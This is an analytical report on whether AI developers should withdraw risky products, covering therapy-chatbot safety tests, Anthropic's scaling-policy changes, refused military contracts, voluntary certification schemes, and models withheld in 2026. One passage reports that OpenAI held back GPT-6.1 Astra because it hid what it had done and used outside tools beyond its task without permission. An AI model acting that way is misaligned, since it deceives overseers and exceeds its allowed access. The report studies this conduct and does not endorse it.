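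The best result for a therapy app comes from a study by researchers who mostly worked for the app's maker, Slingshot AI. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared Slingshot's Ash, which Yara also recommended, with six general-purpose models on questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It found potentially harmful content in 6.2% of Ash's replies and in 18% to 52% of the other models' replies.

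They also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a kind of analysis very few companies have published. Among the conversations an automated judge flagged, clinicians found three about self-harm in which the user did not receive crisis resources. In a separate random sample of 600 conversations, all six users who mentioned suicide or self-harm received them. This sample result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.5% of all conversations. A user who receives a hotline number may also still come to harm.

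Ash's lead depended partly on how the tester phrased the question. When the tester added that the information was for a presentation, Ash's rate of harmful replies about self-harm and suicide rose from 0.4% to 10%, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's. Ash was also far less willing to answer questions about suicide directly. It answered only 5% of those that clinicians considered very low risk, while the GPT-5 models answered all of them. Some of Ash's safety may therefore come from withholding harmless information, which could send users back to a less cautious chatbot.

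The general-purpose models in this comparison also lacked the extra safeguards that companies build into consumer products like ChatGPT, so the gap between Ash and ChatGPT could be much smaller than the test measured.

Trials of whether the products help are no more decisive. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* describes a three-week trial in which 147 people used a therapy chatbot, a general-purpose one or neither. The two chatbots did about equally well against depression. But in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that their specialized chatbot reduced depression and anxiety more than ChatGPT did over 28 days.

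A third comparison, between specialized therapy chatbots and general-purpose models, may never happen. *How Does That Large Language Model Make You Feel?* reports that Nicholas Jacobson, who developed a chatbot called Therabot, said internal data showed it was better than general-purpose models. He will not run a trial against them because he considers it unethical to give patients something so unsafe. The psychiatrist John Torous, by contrast, sees general-purpose models getting safer quickly and thinks companies selling specialized ones will have to test against them to justify themselves.

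### The main substitute

Most displaced users of therapy apps probably go to general-purpose chatbots, because so many people already have one. The general-purpose assistants in Brewster and colleagues' sample had a median of 152 million visits a month, compared with 1.8 million for the companions. *VERA-MH* (2026) reports that one in eight American adolescents and young adults uses chatbots for some form of mental health support. Spichak cites a survey of more than 1,800 US adults in which 35% used AI for this purpose more than once a week. People often say they choose chatbots because the conversation feels private and carries no stigma (*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 2025), and these reasons apply as much to ChatGPT as they did to Woebot.

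Teenagers who used Character.AI for romance or role-play are a harder case because a general-purpose assistant may refuse to play the part they want. That is presumably why PolyBuzz ranks as a closer competitor to Character.AI than OpenAI does.

The companies behind general-purpose chatbots have made changes for users in distress, including OpenAI's retraining of ChatGPT in 2025. Meta announced controls that let parents block their children from chatting with its AI characters. A 2026 review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found that newer chatbots respond much better than older ones when a young person explicitly states a wish to die. They still miss indirect hints, and most tests are short. Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, a psychologist at Stanford, told Spichak that safeguards "degrade over time" when someone talks to a chatbot for months.

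Progress has not been steady either. In the Ash comparison, GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 12% of the questions about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. Parental alerts can also fail. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a blog post by Brinsa, mentions a test in which two of four parent accounts linked to ChatGPT received no warning during deliberately dangerous conversations.

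So many people already use these chatbots that such changes probably matter more than any single closure. There is no evidence that Woebot's exit or Character.AI's ban caused these changes. Lawsuits and publicity put pressure on all the companies at once.

### What the harm condition gives

None of the tests measures how often chatbots harm users. But if harm were proportional to the test scores, and people who stopped using chatbots came to no harm, the scores would give a break-even diversion rate for each kind of move, which is the share of users who would have to make that move for total harm to stay the same.

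| Product withdrawn | Where users go | Scores | Total harm rises if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy app (Ash) | Safest general-purpose model in the same test | 6.2% and 18% | More than 34% move |
| Therapy app (Ash) | Least safe general-purpose model in the same test | 6.2% and 52% | More than 12% move |
| Companion apps | General-purpose chatbots, on average | 15.1 and 5.0 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | Companion apps | 2.1 and 15.1 | More than 14% move |

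Ash has not withdrawn, but it stands in here for a careful therapy app. Woebot would need its own row, but no published test seems to have compared it with ChatGPT. Woebot's scripts probably gave it a low rate of harmful replies, and many of its users probably moved to another chatbot. If both guesses are right, its closure could well have raised harm. If Wysa's rating replaced Ash's score, there would be no reason to expect harm to rise.

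The tests give fairly good reason to think that teenagers who moved from Character.AI to most general-purpose chatbots became safer. Those who moved to apps like OpenCharacter, which nobody has tested, may have become less safe. Suppose those apps are three times as dangerous as Character.AI and general-purpose chatbots are a third as dangerous. Total harm could rise only if more than a quarter of the teenagers who moved chose the more dangerous apps, and if enough of the excluded teenagers moved at all. We don't know how many moved or what share of them chose those apps.

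The harm rate among those who stopped is also a guess. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents surveyed said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, so stopping could protect many teenagers. But that figure covers all chatbots, and teenagers who suddenly lose a companion they depend on may be at particular risk. On balance, Character.AI's ban more likely reduced harm than increased it, mainly because its product scored so badly.

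The last row of the table suggests a larger risk. If developers stopped the safer general-purpose chatbots from talking to distressed users, total harm could rise even if only one user in seven moved to a companion app.

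## Should a leading AI company stay in because others would do worse?

The companies that build the most capable AI models face the same choice as Yara's founders, but on a larger scale. If one of them stops, its rivals will carry on, and some may take fewer precautions. Anthropic has used this argument to explain why it no longer promises to stop. Most of the harm it has in mind, such as an attack with a biological weapon, would fall on people who never used the product.

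### Anthropic's case

Since 2023 Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did, but Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise it if other developers did not keep to similar commitments.

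Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that commitment. The company reasoned that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the paused developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

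In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added practical reasons. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had become dangerous. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a large laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high. It also said that the federal government cared more about competitiveness than safety, and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards that the most capable models would need. It cited a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

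Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, has defended it at greater length. He wanted the policy to make companies build safeguards sooner and to give lawmakers tested practices to copy, and he never saw it as a way to bring about a voluntary pause. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the policy's higher danger thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the required security by then without pausing, perhaps for years. He expects outsiders would treat such a pause as crying wolf, because Anthropic could not prove the danger was real. But he thinks a pause by one company could someday be the best way to warn others of the danger, depending on the evidence and the politics.

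### What the policy dropped and what it kept

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to maintain its protections against chemical and biological weapons, publish reports on its models' risks every three to six months, and have outsiders review some of those reports. It also sets public, nonbinding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one that it met almost three months early, an automated system for finding ways around its own filters. These goals put some pressure on the company, but Anthropic chooses them and grades its own results.

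The argument about the weakest protections still appears almost word for word in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. In this version, Anthropic promises to delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that could roughly replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them.

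Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is the situation the argument is about and probably the most likely one. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 33% chance that all five would meet it.

Anthropic may still pause in such a race. In April, it clarified that it can pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026), and version 3.4 of its policy adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promises do not cover. The old policy would have required it to stop or openly change the policy.

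### What has to be true

The case for a careful AI company staying in depends on four premises: other companies would take its place if it left, those companies would be less safe, the careful company has influence that it would lose by leaving, and its presence does not speed up the race so much that the benefits disappear.

Even if all four are true, they do not rule out a delay. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company's new model would cause 2 serious incidents a month if it had the market to itself, and that a rival's equivalent, due in two months, would cause 6. If both were on sale, they would split the market evenly and cause 4 a month in total.

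| The careful company's choice | Incidents in the first 2 months | Incidents in the next 10 months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| Never release | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Release when the rival does | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Waiting two months is the best choice, and never releasing the model is the worst, as Anthropic's argument implies. But the company could lose customers while it waits. If it ended up with less than 40% of the market instead of half, releasing at once would have been better. An early release could also spur the rival to finish sooner. If the rival finished a month sooner, the total for releasing now would rise to 46.

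The best evidence of influence comes from the early years of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one, and that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. This is the company's own assessment, but the sequence of events fits it. However, others copied the policy when it was strict, and if Anthropic's example influences its rivals, relaxing the policy could lead them to relax theirs.

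Whether Anthropic's presence speeds up the race is harder to test, because nobody can observe the industry without it. Its models compete directly with OpenAI's and Google's, so they almost certainly put some pressure on those companies to move faster. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to accept that speed is a problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, including whether they are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong.

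### Customers that AI companies refused

Refused government contracts are a good test of whether others fill the gap, since the buyer usually still wants the work done.

Google's contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage program, ran out in 2019. Thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against the work, and about a dozen had resigned. The Pentagon continued the program with other contractors, and Palantir, which builds data-analysis software for governments, became the most important of them. In 2024 Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and the Pentagon raised the ceiling to about $1.3 billion in 2025.

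The software is now used for much more than sorting footage. Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that US forces had used it to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that soldiers in one unit correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the software. This reporting shows that the work continued and that the system made mistakes, but it doesn't show that Google's version would have made fewer. Google might have insisted on narrower uses, or the Pentagon might have used Google's software in the same way.

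After the Maven protests, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped that pledge in February 2025, and its leaders argued that democracies should lead in AI development. This is the argument for staying in, applied to countries instead of companies. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a chatbot platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model. Google's refusal therefore kept its own technology out of some military work for several years but did not stop that work.

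IBM announced in June 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software, citing mass surveillance and racial profiling. Within three days, Amazon suspended police use of its system for a year, later extending the suspension indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed its use. Police forces could still buy from specialists such as NEC and Idemia, or from Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. IBM had earned little from the product, so few customers had to find another supplier.

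Clearview was almost certainly worse on privacy than the companies that left, but it may have been more accurate. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) found that an IBM product for guessing a person's gender from a photograph was wrong for about 35% of darker-skinned women and under 1% of lighter-skinned men. Clearview's software for matching faces did well in US government tests in 2021. The two tests measured different tasks, but a supplier with fewer scruples may still make fewer errors. IBM's exit was also incomplete. In 2023 it took a contract worth about $70 million to work on a British government biometrics system that included face matching.

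In 2026, Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer but refused its terms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

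OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work within hours of the breakdown in late February, accepting "all lawful purposes" as the standard. It said it also opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, and that existing law, its technical controls and its security-cleared staff would prevent both. After heavy criticism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked opportunistic, and the company added explicit wording against domestic surveillance of Americans.

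The Pentagon therefore had a replacement almost immediately, on terms closer to the ones it wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether the replacement is more dangerous, because that depends on how well OpenAI's controls hold, and the work is classified. Anthropic's stand may still have done some good by drawing public attention to the two limits, which probably made it harder for OpenAI to leave the wording vague.

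The dispute also shows that a supplier can lose its influence by trying to use it. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A California court had found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation. If the appeals ruling stands, a company that stays in to press for safer terms may be removed by a government customer for doing so.

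In all three cases the customer found other suppliers, which was easier because each customer had several capable companies to choose from. Nobody has compared the replacements with the companies that withdrew, so these cases don't show that the replacements caused more harm.

### Two models held back in September 2026

When a company withholds a model, the argument for staying in depends on whether rivals rush to offer something similar. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Two days later, Google limited its new Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of testers working on cybersecurity.

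| Date in 2026 | Company | Action |
|---|---|---|
| September 28 | OpenAI | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Late September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Released Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| September 30 | Google | Limited Gemini 4 Argon to selected testers |
| October 13 | Google | Opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 |
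| November 17 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| November 30 | Anthropic | Announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model |

OpenAI withheld its model because of how it behaved. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, cites an interview in which Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not follow instructions closely enough, tried to hide what it had and had not done, and used outside tools and services beyond its task without asking permission. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reports that Jain said OpenAI also wanted development to be safe inside the company. Withholding a deceptive model from customers does not protect the company's own systems if its staff keep using it.

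OpenAI's customers could stay with the company because they still had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and OpenAI brought out the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol within days. When a company withholds an upgrade, many users will stay on its older model, so the diversion rate is probably much lower than when an app closes. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, arrived seven weeks later. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, it scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers still complained of unproductive loops and of tasks the model abandoned too soon.

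Google gave its testers early access to Gemini 4 Argon. Schenck (2026) wrote in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* that the company would widen access once it was convinced the model was robust enough, beginning with subscribers to its most expensive plan. He told people who didn't pay not to expect access soon. But Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* that developers, companies, scientists and consumers would get access, 13 days after the restriction. That could have been long enough to fix particular problems the testers found, but hardly long enough for defenders to repair much of the world's software.

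Rivals kept releasing models throughout these weeks, but nothing suggests they did so because OpenAI or Google had held back. Companies prepare such releases months ahead, and Schenck observed that new models were already arriving almost every week. No one published a comparison showing that the models on sale were more deceptive than GPT-6.1 Astra. If the fault was unique to that model, a competitor's product would have been safer. The argument for staying in applies better when a company withholds a model for being too capable, because a rival's equivalent would carry the same danger.

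The November delay fits less well with the claim that competition makes caution too expensive. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections against unauthorized hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January if progress was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a year-long delay. Still, three leading companies held back a model for safety reasons within about nine weeks, and none seems to have suffered badly for it.

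### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described a dilemma much like Anthropic's. George, a chemist who badly needs work, could have a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, someone more zealous will do the research. A simple count of the consequences favors taking the job. Williams thought this leaves out George's integrity, since it treats his deepest convictions as just one more item to add up.

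George can slow the research by being less zealous than his replacement. A leading AI company can't do the same, because its influence on customers, rivals and governments depends on having models about as good as anyone's. This puts two of the premises in tension, because the harder Anthropic works to keep its influence, the more it probably speeds up the race.

Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), including the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If every bandit steals one bowl, each has plainly harmed somebody. If every bandit instead takes one bean from each bowl, the whole village still goes hungry, but each bandit can claim to have harmed nobody because no villager could notice the loss of a single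 bean. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's share of the total harm, even when nobody can perceive that share. The same reasoning applies to a company that says its latest release speeds up the race only slightly.

The claim that another person would do exactly the same thing is harder to answer. If the replacement is certain and just as harmful, refusing has no direct effect. But Glover thought people who use this excuse tend to overlook side effects. A refusal can encourage other people to refuse, and taking part can make the next person more willing to join in. He also discussed a principle drawn from the Russian writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who accepted that lies might rule the world but would not let them do so through him. If George followed that principle without exception, he would have to refuse even if his refusal led to worse weapons.

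Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act alone makes no difference. Suppose five companies are racing and any four would produce the same danger without the fifth. Each can truthfully claim that leaving would not reduce the danger, but together they create all of it. They have a strong reason to stop together, though it does not follow that any one of them should leave on its own.

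### The critics

Several companies have used the argument, some of them against one another, and each new company meant to make the race safer has also added a competitor. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control the technology. Some of OpenAI's senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted to put more emphasis on safety. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started xAI in 2023 and presented it as a safer alternative.

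OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* includes a version of this argument by allowing the company to relax its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the change, and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. But if every company may relax its requirements when another does, one careless release could lead them all to do so.

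Defenders of staying in can reply that the argument that others would do worse may be true of the most careful company, even if other companies misuse it. But a company is poorly placed to judge whether it is the most careful, and if five developers each believe they are, at least four of them are wrong.

The argument also suits Anthropic, which keeps its revenue while its staff keep their jobs and can believe they are protecting the public by doing so. That does not make the argument false, but it is a reason to ask what evidence would persuade Anthropic to stop. Version 3.4 specifies this only for cases where Anthropic is well ahead or all its competitors are careful. Anthropic's defenders can point out that it sometimes accepts losses for its principles. In the same week that it relaxed its scaling policy, it refused the Pentagon's terms, which lost it a government customer and led to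 months of litigation.

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) summarizes the charge that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and that in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some of the signers want AI to develop faster, so the number of signatures does not measure how many people think Anthropic should pause.

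Many critics also worry that a careful company makes the AI race look respectable. Researchers who would not work for a careless developer may join a careful one and improve its models, and politicians may conclude that the industry can regulate itself. On this view, Anthropic's reputation does more harm than its safeguards prevent. But the same reputation makes its warnings harder to dismiss. When Amodei called for federal pauses in AI training, he was arguing against his company's short-term interest in selling advanced AI. Nobody has measured either effect. The objection would be strongest if Anthropic's presence had delayed regulation, but the company claims it helped bring about the laws in California, New York and Europe.

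### Between leaving and staying

A developer can commit in advance to stop under certain conditions, as Anthropic did in its two promises to delay. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In each case, the company itself decides whether the conditions have been met. Such promises would be more useful if they applied in a close race and outsiders could check the trigger. For instance, a company could promise to hold back any model that deceives testers more often than a published limit allows, whatever its rivals are selling.

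A company can promise a short delay more easily than an open-ended one because it gives up less and still has time to fix a known fault. But a short delay does little about a danger that takes years to solve. In October 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that rules on releasing individual models might not be enough. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company was preparing proposals on how fast AI research itself should go.

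Developers could also agree to hold back together. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed this on November 30, the day Anthropic announced its delay. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), companies would agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and pass each one only after showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

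They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of ten, and better predictors score lower. The measure is conveniently a single number. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies could keep the score within the limit while improving their models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior. Kaplan still published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

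A joint limit addresses the main weakness of stopping alone. The diversion rate would count only users who moved to suppliers outside the agreement, so it should fall as more companies join. But buyers can still turn to willing sellers who are left out. When IBM, Amazon and Microsoft all stepped back from facial recognition within days, the police still had Clearview and the specialist suppliers. An agreement among American AI companies would likewise leave Chinese developers free to continue. The companies would also have to verify one another's compliance and avoid breaking competition law.

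A developer that leaves can try to make the remaining products safer by publishing its safeguards, as Yara did. A frontier company would have much more to share, including its filters, its safety tests and the results that worried it. It would have to withhold details that might help attackers, and the filters would become less effective as people found ways around them. Rivals would also have to be willing to adopt the safeguards. In the earlier invented example with 80% diversion, the extra harm would disappear if the rivals' harm rate fell by about 12%. That would be plausible if the departing firm's safeguards were cheap to adopt and clearly worked.

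## Do voluntary standards and certificates keep quality up?

Rivals have more reason to adopt a departing firm's safeguards if customers reward them for it. Certification could help by showing customers which products are safer. Some careful firms leave because buyers won't pay for care they can't see, so certification could also keep those firms in the market.

### What a certificate has to do

A certificate helps careful firms only if careless ones find it too expensive to get. In the earlier invented market of five chatbots, the safest cost $80 more per user to run than the most dangerous, and informed users would pay $5 more than either one cost to run. Suppose a certifier charges $2 per user for a certificate, and users believe every certified product is as safe as the safest one. The safest firm buys the certificate and makes $3 per user. The most dangerous firm could qualify honestly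 only by spending $80 more per user on care. But if the certifier only reads a form, that firm can lie on it, pay the $2 and charge users $80 more.

So the certifier has to check firms' claims. If a firm caught lying loses only its fee, the certifier must catch more than 97% of liars to make lying unprofitable. If the firm must also pay a penalty of $80 a user, catching about half is enough. Buyers also have to notice the seal, or a careful firm gains nothing from it.

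Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, gives a simple test of whether a seal tells buyers anything. Seeing it should make a buyer more confident only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

For a seal to be a good sign, trustworthy firms must be more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Suppose 90% of firms are trustworthy. If 30% of the trustworthy firms and 10% of the others hold the seal, then 96% of the firms with a seal are trustworthy. If 10% of the trustworthy firms and 20% of the others hold it, only 82% are, and buyers would do better to choose firms without the seal.

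### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to show on their sign-up and checkout pages. Microsoft and eBay displayed it, and in 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed private seals as an alternative to regulating online privacy.

Edelman checked about 500,000 of the most popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested sites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail arrived, and installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites (50 of 924) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The seal failed Edelman's test because about 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites held it, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones.

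Certified sites tend to be more complicated, which gives them more ways to fail an automated test. But the difference remained when Edelman looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and when he adjusted for traffic and type of site. One certified site, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single email address entered there received 485 messages a week.

TRUSTe had little reason to be strict, because it charged up to $7,999 a year and earned no certification fee from applicants it rejected. It relied mostly on what sites said about themselves, and according to one report it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints from users since January 2003 and decided that none required a site to change anything.

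Responding to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It added that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred toward calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe erred toward trusting them. Of the four bad sites Edelman had named, TRUSTe said that two had left the program, one had been listed by mistake, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification program. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman answered that one of the departed sites had held the seal for more than 13 months and that the mistaken listing had lasted at least 17 months.

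TRUSTe reasonably objected to the measure, because its rules covered what a site told users about their data and did not restrict spyware or the amount of email. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But someone who sees a seal with "trust" in its name probably doesn't expect spyware from the site.

Later events also support him. The FTC (2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 and admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

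The seal seems to have become less reliable as more sites adopted it. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, but 1.8% of those certified in January 2000 were, and 3.4% of those certified in January 2006. These counts include less popular sites, and Edelman had to assume that each site had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good reputation, which worse sites could then exploit because users were slow to learn.

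A competing seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, was stricter, requiring applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. SiteAdvisor rated only 3 of the 287 sites with this seal (1%) as untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the general rate. A count that low would occur by chance roughly one time in 13, so the evidence that sites with the seal were more trustworthy is suggestive at best.

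The stricter seal also struggled to grow. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants. It later stopped accepting new applicants, apparently because too few sites wanted it, while TRUSTe continued. The market for certificates can therefore lose its careful suppliers too.

### The chemical industry's promise

A trade association can also require all its members to follow a standard it writes, as the US Chemical Manufacturers Association did in 1989 with Responsible Care. Five years earlier, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. The program's codes covered more than 100 management practices. For example, they required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Members graded their own progress, with no requirement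 for outside checks, and the association had expelled no one for falling short.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical firms, using the toxic releases that plants must report to the government. Members polluted more than other firms in the same lines of business. Between 1990 and 1996 they improved no faster than those firms, and in some analyses more slowly. Firms that joined or left during that period showed no significant change.

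King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their releases more fully. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement that Responsible Care had not caused. Large firms and well-known firms were more likely to join, which makes sense if the program mainly protected reputations.

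### Schemes that changed behavior

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects its members' plants. Joseph Rees, who studied it in detail, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. The institute had few members, and regulation limited competition among them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also backed it. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The institute's success is therefore weak evidence that voluntary standards can work without the law.

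ISO 14001, an international standard for how companies manage their effects on the environment, is a better example of a certificate that worked. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities that the government regulated as major air polluters. They found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after allowing for past emissions and violations. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, but it does require an outside auditor, which probably helps explain the better result. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, King says that the more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance and have some outside threat to discipline their members.

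An outside auditor is not enough if the company chooses and pays that auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many factories to hire someone to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment there, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For half of the factories, chosen at random, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories went on to pollute less. The audits were compulsory, so the experiment doesn't show which firms would volunteer, but it is unusually good evidence about who should pay auditors.

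### Dietary supplements

Dietary supplements in the United States are sold under a mostly voluntary quality system. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 lets companies sell vitamins, herbs and similar products without first proving to the government that they are safe or effective. The FDA doesn't approve the labels in advance either. It sets manufacturing rules, inspects factories, and can act against a product once it is on sale, as it did with the stimulant ephedra. Compliance with the manufacturing rules is poor. ConsumerLab's *FDA Finds Problems at 49% of Supplement Manufacturing Sites* (2026) reports that 49.1% of the 800 factories the FDA inspected in fiscal 2025 received letters about noncompliance.

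A careful manufacturer can apply for a mark from USP, a standards body for medicines, or from NSF, a nonprofit that tests consumer products. NSF audits the factory twice a year, compares the product's contents with its label and looks for contaminants, according to *Dietary supplements in integrative oncology*. It doesn't necessarily test every batch. USP's mark requires a written standard for each ingredient, and most supplement ingredients have none. Neither mark shows that a product works. Pieter Cohen, a Harvard internist who has worked closely with NSF, told Consumer Reports that a certified supplement could still cause serious side effects.

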